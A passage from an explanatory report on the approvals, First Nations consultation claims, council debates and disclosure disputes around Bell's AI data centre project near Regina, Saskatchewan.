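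The farmland purchase needs an exemption because Saskatchewan generally limits publicly traded companies to 10 acres of farmland. The two bylaws also need provincial approval, since changes to a rural municipality's zoning and community plan normally take effect only after the Minister of Government Relations approves them. The provincial government, which promoted the expansion, therefore also has the final say on its zoning.

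In mid-November, Bell said the expansion was still awaiting approvals. None of the outstanding decisions in the table is known to have been made since.

| Decision | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning, first phase | RM council | Granted 9 February |
| Development agreement, first phase | RM council | Granted 20 April |
| Provincial assessment, first phase | Environment minister | None carried out |
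| Federal assessment, first phase | Impact Assessment Agency | Request refused 5 June |
| Data Centre Framework, expansion | Province | Approval announced 14 September |
| Rezoning and community plan, expansion | RM council | Passed 5 November |
| Sign-off on the two expansion bylaws | Minister of Government Relations | No decision announced |
| Purchase of 895 acres of farmland | Farm Land Security Board | Outstanding |
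| Development agreement, expansion | New RM council | Outstanding |
| Provincial assessment, expansion | Environment minister | Outstanding |
| Gas plant: zoning and environmental assessments | Local council, province and probably Ottawa | Outstanding; no site announced |

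## First Nations' support and objections

George Gordon First Nation is a partner in Bell's project. Standing Buffalo Dakota Nation says Bell is building on territory the Nation never gave up, and in October it threatened to go to court. Carry the Kettle First Nation wants work to stop until governments have assessed the project and consulted its people. Each Nation has its own chief and council, and none can consent on behalf of the others.

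### The duty to consult

The Supreme Court of Canada set out the main rules on consultation in *Haida Nation*, a 2004 case about logging in British Columbia. A government must consult an Indigenous people when it knows that they have a right, or a credible claim to one, and it is considering a decision that could harm that right. They do not have to prove the right first.

How much a government must do depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the likely harm, but it does not have to give the Nation a veto. If the claim is weak and the likely harm minor, the government may only have to give notice, share information and discuss any concerns. If the claim is strong and the likely harm serious, it may have to give the Nation a formal part in the decision, explain the outcome in writing and offer accommodation, which means changing the project to reduce the harm or compensating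 for it.

Companies do not owe First Nations the duty to consult. A province can ask a company to send out information and hold meetings, but the province remains responsible for whether the consultation was adequate. Hudes reported that Bell told Standing Buffalo it had already carried out the consultations the province requested. It is unclear which Nations those consultations involved or what they covered. If the province relied on them, any gaps are more a legal problem for the province than for Bell.

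It is hard to argue that the province had a duty to consult First Nations about building on private farmland. Saskatchewan's consultation policy covers decisions that could affect hunting, fishing, trapping and traditional uses of land, such as gathering plants. It applies to unoccupied Crown land and to other land where Indigenous people have a right of access. In *Badger* (1996), the Supreme Court held that treaty hunting rights do not extend to private land that is visibly used in a way that is incompatible with hunting. A ploughed field usually meets that test. The province can therefore argue that building on this land required little or no consultation.

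That argument is weaker for effects off the site, such as contaminated groundwater. It also does not address Aboriginal title, a right to the land itself based on a people's occupation of it before the Crown asserted sovereignty. The province's policy rejects claims that such title still exists in Saskatchewan, but it cannot settle a constitutional question. The law on title and private land is unsettled. In 2025 a British Columbia court found that the Cowichan Tribes held title to an area that included private property, and governments appealed.

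A challenger would also have to identify a government decision. The RM's votes may not qualify, because British Columbia's appeal court ruled in 2012 that a municipality there had no independent duty to consult. Provincial decisions are more likely to qualify, including SaskPower's agreement to supply the first phase and several approvals that the expansion still needs.

### George Gordon First Nation

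*New AI Data Centre sparks concerns for member of George Gordon First Nation* (Raine, 2026) reports that George Gordon's main community is well north of Regina, but that the Nation acquired land bordering the data centre site in 2019. The Nation has since partnered with Bell and the provincial government, and its business arm provided services on the site early in construction. In November Bibic said Bell was working with the Nation so the community would benefit through jobs and "other co-development ideas".

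The word "ideas" suggests that part of the arrangement is still under discussion. It is unclear whether George Gordon has an ownership share, guaranteed jobs or contracts, or any claim on revenue from the expansion. The difference matters to the Nation because site work brings in most of its money while the crews are there, whereas a share of the revenue could last as long as the data centre does.

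Janna Pratt, a member of the Nation who lives in Regina, told Raine that many people disagree with having a data centre nearby. She accepts that the land is "technically up to Chief and council". But she says the Nation bought the land across the road to turn it into a reserve for its members. She would like it used for community hubs that could help reconnect people with their culture, and she thinks the data centre limits what the Nation can do there.

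How much the data centre would affect neighbouring land depends on how the land is used. Constant fan noise would be a serious problem for housing or a place of ceremony. It would hardly affect a warehouse or a contractor's yard, which might even benefit from having Bell next door. George Gordon's leaders may have had commercial uses in mind when they chose to work with the company.

Pratt also doubts that many people in her community will get jobs at the finished data centre. She guesses "one or two out of a nation of thousands". There is no public hiring figure to check this against, but the first phase will have only about 80 permanent jobs. A tenth of those would be about eight jobs for members of the Nation.

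She expects the data centre to produce toxic water that Bell will have to dump somewhere. Her worry is partly justified, because although the sealed loop has no routine discharge, someone will eventually have to dispose of the fluid.

Pratt says the RM denied her motion to speak at a meeting. She is probably the George Gordon delegate the council voted not to hear on 20 April. A member of the Nation also filed the first request for a federal assessment in May. There is clearly some dissent within George Gordon, but its extent is unknown.

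The dissenters are in a weak legal position because governments owe the duty to consult to the Nation as a whole and normally deal with its elected leadership. A member who thinks the chief and council made a bad deal would usually have to challenge it through the Nation's own politics.

### Standing Buffalo's claim to the land

Standing Buffalo's community is about 75 kilometres northeast of Regina. The Nation can describe the land as unceded because it did not sign Treaty 4, the 1874 agreement between the Crown and First Nations that covers the area around Regina. Under the treaty's written text, the signatories surrendered their land, although many First Nations dispute that they agreed to this.

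Wayne Goodwill, an elder of the Nation, told CBC News that Dakota people lived on the land long before the treaties. He said hunting and gathering were getting harder every year as development spread and access to traditional grounds shrank (interview summarised in Blake, 2026, *First Nation Says Bell AI Data Centre in Saskatchewan Is on Its Land*).

The Nation would need more than the absence of a treaty to establish title. Benjamin Ralston, who teaches Aboriginal law at the University of Saskatchewan, told CBC that it would have to produce evidence of historic use and occupation. That could be difficult around Regina because courts normally require proof that a people controlled the land exclusively, and Cree, Saulteaux, Nakoda and Métis people also lived and hunted there. The federal government long treated the Dakota as refugees from the United States and apologised for this in 2024.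 The apology removed one obstacle to hearing their claims but did not recognise title to any particular land.

Ralston also pointed out that the duty to consult can arise before anyone proves title. A court would first ask whether the claim is credible and what new harm the project could do to it. New harm may be harder for Standing Buffalo to show, because farmers had ploughed this land for generations and the data centre itself takes away little hunting or gathering. Goodwill objects to the combined effect of many developments, most of which happened long before Bell arrived.

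The Nation has a more specific interest in water. Wascana Creek runs through Regina and into the Qu'Appelle River, which flows east to the lakes beside Standing Buffalo's reserve. Contaminated runoff that reached the creek could therefore travel towards the community. The sealed cooling loop and retention ponds would probably keep the amount small, but the Nation would need the drainage and groundwater reports to judge that for itself.

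Bell often mentions its partnership with George Gordon when it answers critics, but that partnership resolves nothing for Standing Buffalo. As Ralston noted, an agreement with one First Nation does not automatically meet a government's obligations to another.

### The letters between Standing Buffalo and Bell

On 2 October, the day before the Regina march, Chief Rodger Redman wrote to Bibic and gave Bell ten business days to answer. He asked for Bell's correspondence with regulators and for technical documents on the cooling system, the life cycle of the computing equipment, and any planned expansion, including its power supply. *Bell Won't Share AI Data Centre Documents With Sask. First Nation* (Blake, 2026) quotes him as saying the Nation needed a "clear understanding" of the project's technical basis, environmental effects and approvals. *Sask. First Nation demands consultation on AI data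 centre near Regina* (Hayter, 2026) reports that the letter also covered groundwater monitoring and the eventual restoration of the site.

Two of Redman's broader claims to Hayter are doubtful. One is that an environmental impact assessment "was done on one" of the data centres before Bell quadrupled the project. But neither the province nor Ottawa assessed the first phase, which strengthens his complaint.

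He also said Bell wants to use a third of the province's natural gas. Saskatchewan uses roughly a billion cubic feet a day, and an efficient 900 MW plant running at 90 per cent of capacity would burn about 130 million, or about an eighth. Even a less efficient plant would use less than a fifth. That is still a large new demand, and his question about how it would affect people's gas bills is fair.

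Dan Rink of Bell AI Fabric replied on 16 October, within the deadline. He gave information about cooling, water, power use, equipment recycling and the site's eventual closure, and offered to meet the chief and council. According to Bamhour, he said the data centre would not draw water from the aquifer or discharge any into it, and that Bell was monitoring neighbouring wells. Blake says the information in the reply was already publicly available.

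Rink refused to hand over the underlying documents. He described many of them as technical reports, commercial agreements and correspondence with regulators. Bell, he wrote, does not release such material "outside the regulatory processes they were prepared for" or the agreements that govern it. (Blake's account comes from CTV News, which BCE owns. Standing Buffalo published Bell's reply online, and Redman has separately said that what he received was incomplete.)

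Bell has an ordinary business reason to keep its contracts with tenants and suppliers private. That reason applies less clearly to a groundwater study, which Bell could redact or share under a confidentiality agreement. Bell's appeal to the regulatory process is also weak for the first phase, which never went through an environmental assessment.

The refusal leaves Standing Buffalo unable to check Bell's main assurances. Bell has promised not to draw from the aquifer, but that does not address whether deep piles or a leaking lagoon could contaminate it. Assessing that risk would take soil surveys, pile designs and well-test results, the kind of technical material Redman asked for.

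Redman told Bamhour that Standing Buffalo has its own published process for reviewing development that may affect its rights and territory. Elders and technical experts were preparing to assess the project, and he wanted Bell to take part. Bell had offered a meeting, and Standing Buffalo replied that any meeting would only be for sharing information and would not replace consultation by the Crown or signal consent.

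That condition makes legal sense because governments sometimes cite a company's meetings as evidence that they consulted. A Nation preparing for court therefore has good reason to say beforehand whether a meeting will count as consultation. The condition may also have made the offer less attractive to Bell, which could spend time on meetings and still face a lawsuit.

Standing Buffalo gave Bell until 5 p.m. on 16 November to say whether it would share the documents and join the review. Before Bell's first reply, the Nation had warned of "substantial and far-reaching legal proceedings". It is unconfirmed whether Bell changed its answer by the new deadline or whether the Nation has since gone to court.

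The threat is credible because Standing Buffalo has gone to court over consultation before. It challenged federal approvals for three oil pipelines and lost in the Federal Court of Appeal in 2009. The court ruled that the energy regulator did not have to decide whether the Crown had met its duty to consult. The Supreme Court set a stricter standard in 2017, holding that a regulator must usually address such concerns when a Nation raises them.

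A new court case would probably have a better chance of affecting the expansion than the first phase. Judges can order more consultation or set an approval aside, but they may be reluctant to stop work on four buildings already under construction. The province has yet to make most of its decisions on the expansion, so a court could still order it to consult first.

### Carry the Kettle First Nation

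On 5 October, two days after the march, Carry the Kettle called on Saskatchewan, Ottawa and Bell to pause the project "until a proper environmental assessment is complete" and until governments have consulted and accommodated the Nation in accordance with the treaty. Its main reserve is about 90 kilometres east of the data centre, according to paNOW's *Carry the Kettle First Nation call on provincial and federal governments* (2026).

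Carry the Kettle's legal position differs from Standing Buffalo's because it is a Treaty 4 Nation and can rely on treaty rights, such as hunting and fishing, without first proving title to the land. MBC Radio's *Carry the Kettle First Nation Calls for Pause on Proposed Data Centre* (2026) lists the Nation's concerns as treaty rights, water, land, wildlife and surrounding communities. The Nation would probably need to explain in more detail how a data centre 90 kilometres away could affect its members' hunting or water before a court required deep consultation.

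*Two First Nations demand engagement on Bell AI Data Centre project* (Cairns, 2026) quotes Carry the Kettle as saying that a project of this scale "cannot go forward without any environmental assessment". Bell expects the province to assess the expansion, so the Nation may get part of what it wants. The pause is a much bigger request because it would also stop the first phase.

The province may have to consult other Nations about the gas plant, because a plant or pipeline on Crown land could affect hunting and gathering much more directly than a building on a ploughed field. It cannot work out which Nations it must consult, or how deeply, until Bell or its partner chooses a site.

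## What critics wanted disclosed, and what they were told

Standing Buffalo's letter was the most formal of many requests for information about Bell's project. Chiong reported that the marchers of 3 October demanded transparency and also opposed the construction itself. Other critics wanted a say before anyone made a decision. Publishing information, consulting people and pausing the project are separate demands, and meeting one does little to meet the others. For example, Bell could publish all its contracts and carry on building.

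### Publish, consult or pause

The critics' least demanding request was for information, since publishing a study would delay nobody. Taya Triffo, who had helped organise the June protest, made this request to Regina's city council in October. Conroy quotes her as saying, "We're just trying to get some basic questions answered." She added that the critics were not filling the gaps with misinformation. Another opponent, Lynn, had asked for "basic answers" in June, so the request had barely changed in four months.

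Consultation on the first phase could only be useful before the RM voted on 20 April. Shanon Zachidniak, the Regina councillor who wanted that vote delayed, could not get on the list of speakers and knew of no public consultation, according to Refdesk's *Sherwood Council Votes Today on Canada's Largest AI Data Centre*, which drew on CBC's reporting. In October there was still time for useful consultation on the expansion, because the RM had not yet rezoned the land and the province had yet to make most of its decisions.

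Carla Beck, the leader of the New Democrats, announced an online petition on 15 September that called for a halt to construction because the Saskatchewan Party government had not consulted local residents, Chiong reported. Local radio described the party as calling for a moratorium on data centres, which would also cover other companies' projects. The number of people who signed the petition is unconfirmed.

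By 1 October the party wanted the province to consult first and then build, according to Simes. Bell could still build under that plan, so the pause seems intended to secure consultation rather than kill the project. The two Change.org petitions from February call for the project to stop altogether.

The expansion prompted the New Democrats' petition, but a pause in construction would have affected little beyond the first phase, the only part Bell was building. About 450 people were working on the site. Two tenants were expecting space from 2027, and Bell might have sought compensation from the province for the delay. A request to withhold the province's remaining approvals for the expansion would have been narrower and much cheaper to grant.

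### What Regina's councillors had been told

Sarah Turnbull, Regina's Ward 5 councillor, complained on 17 September that nobody from the provincial government or the project had come to talk to the city. She wanted to know how the project would affect Regina and wanted the city "to be a partner at the table" (Schick, 2026, *Regina city councillor wants more detail about Bell AI data centre*). The site is diagonally across from the city boundary, near the Saskatchewan Polytechnic campus.

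Turnbull listed air pollution from the expansion's gas plant, wear on nearby roads, noise and groundwater as possible problems. She did not claim to know how serious any of them would be, and said she would know more if anyone had consulted the city. She said she was most alarmed that no one was at the table to make sure Regina was protected.

She was partly wrong about who had spoken with Bell. Within a week she learned that Mayor Chad Bachynski and members of the city's administration "have been consulted by Bell", according to *Regina council expecting updates from Bell on expanded AI data centre* (Smith, 2026). Bell had also offered to meet the council and answer its questions.

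City staff had known about the project for much longer than that. On 26 January they told the RM that they agreed to waive the usual concept plan, citing "unique circumstances" and the fit with the city's own community plan, according to The Energy Mag. The waiver was the RM's idea, CP24's *Regina may soon be home to an AI data centre campus* (2026) suggests. (BCE owns CP24, but this detail does Bell no particular favours.)

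A concept plan shows the planned layout of an area before anyone builds there, including its land uses, roads and main services. It would have covered some of what Turnbull asked about in September. Waiving one is easier to defend for a single 160-acre site with one owner than for the 1,055 acres Bell now wants.

Some information had reached city hall but not all the councillors. Zachidniak had run into the same problem in April, when staff told her in brief emails that they had no concerns. Neither Bell nor the province is to blame for what staff and the mayor did not pass on. Turnbull's complaint about the province is stronger, because Bell's conversations with the mayor were no substitute for the province's own, and there is no public sign that the province briefed the council before announcing the expansion.

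Residents were worse off than councillors. They learn nothing from a private briefing for the mayor, and Turnbull thought that "leaders who don't have any stakes in Regina" had left them out of the decision. In *Regina councillor raises concerns about Bell's data centre expansion*, Olecko (2026) reported Turnbull's remark along with Bell's statement that large projects work best when they are "developed in partnership with the communities they affect".

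### The motion and the debate of 14 October

Turnbull gave notice of a motion with Zachidniak and two other councillors, Victoria Flores and Shobna Radons. It asked city staff to define Regina's role in the project and to report on what the data centre could do to:

- the city's water supply and pipes
- its other infrastructure and the cost of maintaining it
- air quality and emissions
- stormwater and the watershed
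- noise levels
- local ecosystems

The motion also called for continuing consultation with the province and for the results of environmental assessments. There are no results for the first phase because nobody assessed it. Saskatchewan law already requires the province to let the public comment on Bell's impact statement for the expansion, so the city should get that document without a motion.

Turnbull also told Smith that governments had removed some regulations on gas plants, so their owners no longer had to report some emissions. A 900 MW plant would still be far above the 200 MW threshold for a federal assessment. She also asked where the plant will go, and that question remains unanswered.

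The council took up the motion on 14 October and debated it for nearly seven and a half hours. The speakers included residents, industry representatives and Bell executives, among them Dan Rink, the president of Bell AI Fabric, according to Global News' *Regina City Council debates concerns and involvement in Bell's AI Data Centre* (2026). Much of the discussion was about what Regina could do outside city limits and whether people had enough information to judge the project. Supporters called it a major economic opportunity. Critics said there were unanswered questions about the region's water, its power supply and long-term environmental risks.

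A person can want the construction jobs and also want to read the groundwater report, so these two cases do not really conflict. Turnbull made roughly this point afterwards, saying that whether people worried about emissions or hoped for jobs, they "just want to know what's going on".

The acting city manager, Jim Nicol, argued against regular reports. According to Smith (2026), in *Regina City Council votes 5-4 for updates on Bell AI data centre*, he warned that many residents would take them to mean the council had a direct say in the project. "And I respectfully say, in this regard, you do not," he told the councillors. He also expected each report to bring more delegations and another long meeting just as the council was turning to the budget. He said his staff were ready to answer all the motion's questions that day.

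Nicol was right that the RM decides what Bell may build, but staff could explain that at the top of each report. A false impression of the council's powers also seems a small harm next to leaving residents uninformed. His offer to answer everything on the spot was more persuasive because it would have saved staff time, but few people will watch a seven-hour recording to find one answer. A written report would also be much easier to check against Bell's later statements.

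The motion passed 5–4. Regina's council has eleven members, according to the City of Regina's minutes (2026), but Bachynski and Councillor Mark Burton had recused themselves for unconfirmed reasons. Two more votes against the motion would have defeated it. If the four sponsors all voted for it, they needed one more vote to pass it.

The identities of the four councillors who voted no, and their reasons, are also unconfirmed. Nicol's objections may have persuaded some of them, but they could equally have voted no because they thought the day's answers were enough, or because they supported the data centre and saw no reason to keep examining it.

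As of early December, seven weeks after the vote, the city was not known to have published the staff report. Seven weeks is not yet a suspicious delay for a study of six subjects during budget season. But the RM rezoned the expansion land three weeks after the motion passed, so the report had little chance of informing that decision.

### What a city can do outside its limits

Regina cannot refuse Bell a building permit in Sherwood, and the motion does not change that. The city can still get information about the project or influence it in several ways.

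Water is the most useful of these, because the city could require Bell to publish its monthly meter readings as a condition of any new or larger connection. The city can also control how construction traffic uses its streets.

City staff could collect some evidence without relying on Bell. They could put sound meters on land inside the boundary now to record background noise before the first hall opens in 2027, and measure air quality at the same places. This would be fairly cheap. The building site is already noisy, so the best readings would come from nights and holidays, when the crews are away.

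The city can also speak at hearings and comment on the provincial assessment of the expansion. A submission from the city's engineers would probably have more influence than several hundred letters repeating the same worries, particularly if it proposed specific conditions.

The most drastic option is for Regina to apply to annex the site, which would bring it under the city's planning rules. If the RM objected, a provincial board would have to decide. The RM would have a strong reason to object, since it expects to collect property tax from Bell. Annexation also would not undo permits that Bell already has, so it seems unlikely to help the project's opponents.

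The city had an easier opportunity in January, when it could have insisted on a concept plan before the RM's first public hearing. That would have given residents more information while they still had a right to comment. The administration now stresses that the city has no formal role, which is a little awkward because staff gave up part of the role it had.

### The province's answers

Two days after the expansion announcement, Jeremy Harrison, the minister responsible for the province's Crown corporations, appeared on *The Evan Bray Show*, a radio programme on CJME Regina and CKOM Saskatoon. Bray asked whether the expansion was a done deal and whether the province had signed a memorandum of understanding. "This project is going forward," Harrison replied, according to 980 CJME's *Power, jobs and costs* (2026). He then spoke about the project's national importance and noted that two former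 prime ministers, Stephen Harper and Jean Chrétien, had attended the announcement with Carney and Moe.

Bell's answer to the same question is "No". The company has good reason to be more careful than the minister, because its publicly traded parent could face legal claims if it misled investors about its prospects. Bell's answer also fits the facts better, since the memorandum is non-binding and the expansion has no tenant. But Harrison's reply was discouraging for anyone hoping to be consulted, because it left little for a consultation to decide.

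Much of the province's public case for the project was about size and sovereignty. *Bell AI data centre expansion in Sask. announced at investment summit* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that the government called the project one of the largest private investments in Saskatchewan's history. Its size is a reason to want the project, but could equally be a reason to publish more about it, because a larger investment usually means larger public commitments to power lines and pipelines.

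The government conceded little to critics on process. Moe defended the decision not to hold town halls, and the environment minister took more than 200 days to answer the New Democrats' question about the missing assessment. The closest thing to a concession on consultation is a provincial assessment of the expansion, which has yet to take place. It will not cover the commercial terms of the first phase, which are the subject of many of the questions about power bills.

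### Bell's answers

John Watson, who runs Bell's business division, appeared on Bray's programme on 25 September. He took questions on government incentives, water, farmland, natural gas and jobs, according to 980 CJME's *Bell executive answers questions around Regina-area AI data centre* (2026). Bray first asked what had changed since the spring to make Bell want a project four times the size.

Watson gave two reasons. One was that the province had been working on "a set of strict guidelines", which it finished before Ottawa published its own. The other was that he thought Bell had earned trust through five months of fast construction with 14 unions and 32 local companies.

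The province unveiled its Data Centre Framework on 27 August, only 18 days before Bell announced the expansion. If the expansion depended on those guidelines, Bell very likely knew their main points before the public did. Governments often discuss draft rules with the companies affected, and doing so is not improper, but residents near the site had no comparable chance to comment.

Watson's point about trust is fair for unions and contractors, who had seen Bell keep its promises to them. But the protesters who disrupted the RM council's meeting on 23 September had no such dealings with the company, and a contractor's good experience does not let residents check what Bell says about noise or groundwater.

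Bell became easier to question that autumn. Besides the interview, it offered to meet Regina's councillors, sent executives to the October debate, answered Standing Buffalo's letter and kept a project page for residents. In November Mirko Bibic said that BCE had signed on to the federal and provincial principles for data centres and planned "to continue to respect them", Hudes reported. All of these gave people Bell's account of the project, but very few gave them a document that an outside engineer or accountant could check.

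The public forum in Regina had the same limitation. Artificial Intelligence Saskatchewan, a non-profit, held it at the Hotel Saskatchewan on 21 October to explain data centres and let people exchange views. *Saskatchewan weighs its role in the AI data centre boom* (Olecko, 2026) lists IT professionals, students, officials and residents among the attendees. The non-profit's founder, Alex Fallon, said "we have to decide what role Saskatchewan is going to play" in the new industry. An event like this may help people understand that choice, but it was not a consultation, because no government had undertaken to act on what people said there.

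Ray Orb, the RM's interim reeve, and Brittney Senger, a New Democrat member of the legislature, attended as supporters of Bell's data centre. Fifteen days later, Orb's council held its hearing on the expansion land. His support did not disqualify him, since the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 1990 that councillors may favour a project before a hearing if they are open to persuasion. But his support would have given opponents little confidence that the hearing could change the result.

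### What is public and what is not

Some terms of the project are well documented. The RM published its 16 permit conditions before the April vote, and CTV News' *Here are the provisions for the AI data centre agreement* set out the terms. RM staff estimated in a report that the municipality would gain $700,000 a year in property tax, or about 10 per cent more tax revenue, according to The Logic. Four times that amount for the full campus would be $2.8 million a year, so the $8 million Bell expects to add to the RM's tax base is probably not a yearly payment calculated the same way.

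The table lists the items critics asked about most. "None known" means neither Bell nor the public body involved is known to have given a reason.

| Item | Who holds it | What is public, and where | What is not public | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power contract | SaskPower, Bell | 300 MW from the grid (announcements by Bell and the province) | Price, length, any minimum payment, who pays for new lines | None known |
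| Water use | Bell, City of Regina, Water Security Agency | Everyday use compared to an office of 130 people (Bell's project page); summary of the cooling design (RM) | Volume and ingredients of the cooling loop; groundwater reports | Bell does not release technical reports outside the regulatory process |
| Emissions | Bell, SaskPower | SaskPower's fuel mix (annual report) | Any estimate for the first phase or the expansion | None known |
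| Tenants | Bell, Cerebras, CoreWeave | Both names (press reports); value and length of what is probably the Cerebras lease (stock market filing) | The leases; any length for CoreWeave's | Bell does not discuss its contracts |
| Tax and incentives | RM, province, Bell | Expected property tax (RM staff report); Bell's statement that it has received no subsidy | Public spending on power lines, fibre and the gas pipeline, and how much Bell repays | None known |
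| Noise studies | Bell, RM | 70 dB limit and a duty to carry out assessments (development agreement) | Any results; where the limit applies | None known |
| Consultation records | Province, Bell, RM | Bell's reply to Standing Buffalo (published by the Nation); one of the neighbours' four formal requests (RM) | Which Nations Bell consulted for the province; letters to and from regulators | Bell does not release correspondence with regulators outside the regulatory process |

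Some of the undisclosed information may not exist. The first phase had no environmental assessment, so nobody had to estimate its emissions, and there may be no estimate to publish. If so, critics would do better to ask SaskPower to calculate the figure than to demand its release. The expansion's assessment should produce an emissions estimate.

The leases are the easiest item for Bell to justify keeping private. Bell would lose bargaining power with prospective tenants for the expansion if they knew what Cerebras pays, and the public has less at stake in the rent than in the power price. Even so, the most detailed commercial figure made public is the value of what is probably the Sherwood lease, which Cerebras disclosed in a stock market filing. Cerebras has therefore told its investors more about the contract than Bell has told people in Regina.

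Secrecy about the power price is harder to defend. SaskPower is publicly owned and publishes its ordinary industrial rates. Confirming that Bell pays one of those rates would reveal almost nothing to a competitor. If Bell has a special rate, other customers have a strong interest in knowing, because they may have to make up the difference. SaskPower could answer the main question without releasing the contract, by saying whether Bell pays the standard rate and whether it must keep paying if its tenants leave.

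Noise readings have hardly any commercial value, so publishing them would do Bell little harm if its data centre is as quiet as the company says it will be. The neighbours need the readings, and the RM has the authority to require them.

### Freedom-of-information requests and confidentiality

Critics can seek some information without Bell's cooperation. Saskatchewan has one freedom-of-information law for provincial bodies, including SaskPower and other Crown corporations, and a similar one for municipalities. The laws do not cover Bell itself, but they do cover copies of its documents held by public bodies. A resident could ask SaskPower for the power contract, the rural municipality for noise assessments, and Regina for its correspondence with Bell.

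The most likely obstacle is an exemption for business information. A public body must normally refuse to release commercial or technical information that a company supplied in confidence, or information whose release could harm the company's competitive position. Agreed contract terms often don't count as "supplied in confidence" because both sides negotiated them. SaskPower could still argue that disclosure would harm Bell or weaken SaskPower's own position with the next large customer.

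Environmental records have a better chance of release. The law allows a public body to release business information when disclosure serves the public interest in health, safety or the environment and that interest clearly outweighs the harm to the company. A report on whether deep piles could contaminate an aquifer that supplies farm wells seems a good candidate. An applicant who is refused can ask the province's information and privacy commissioner for a review, but the commissioner can only recommend disclosure, so the applicant may have to go to court.

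It is unconfirmed whether anyone has filed an access request about the project, and no results from one have come to light. Rink told Standing Buffalo that agreements governed the release of some of the documents it wanted, so at least some of Bell's contracts probably contain confidentiality terms. It is not known whether Regina's mayor or staff, the RM or George Gordon First Nation signed similar agreements. Such an agreement could explain why staff told councillors so little, but so could ordinary caution about a project outside the city.

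Access requests are also slow. A public body normally has 30 days to respond but can take longer, especially when it has to ask a company whether it objects. The answer to a request filed on the day of the march would have been due around 2 November, three days before the RM rezoned the expansion land. A request filed now could still produce documents before the new council votes on the expansion's development agreement.
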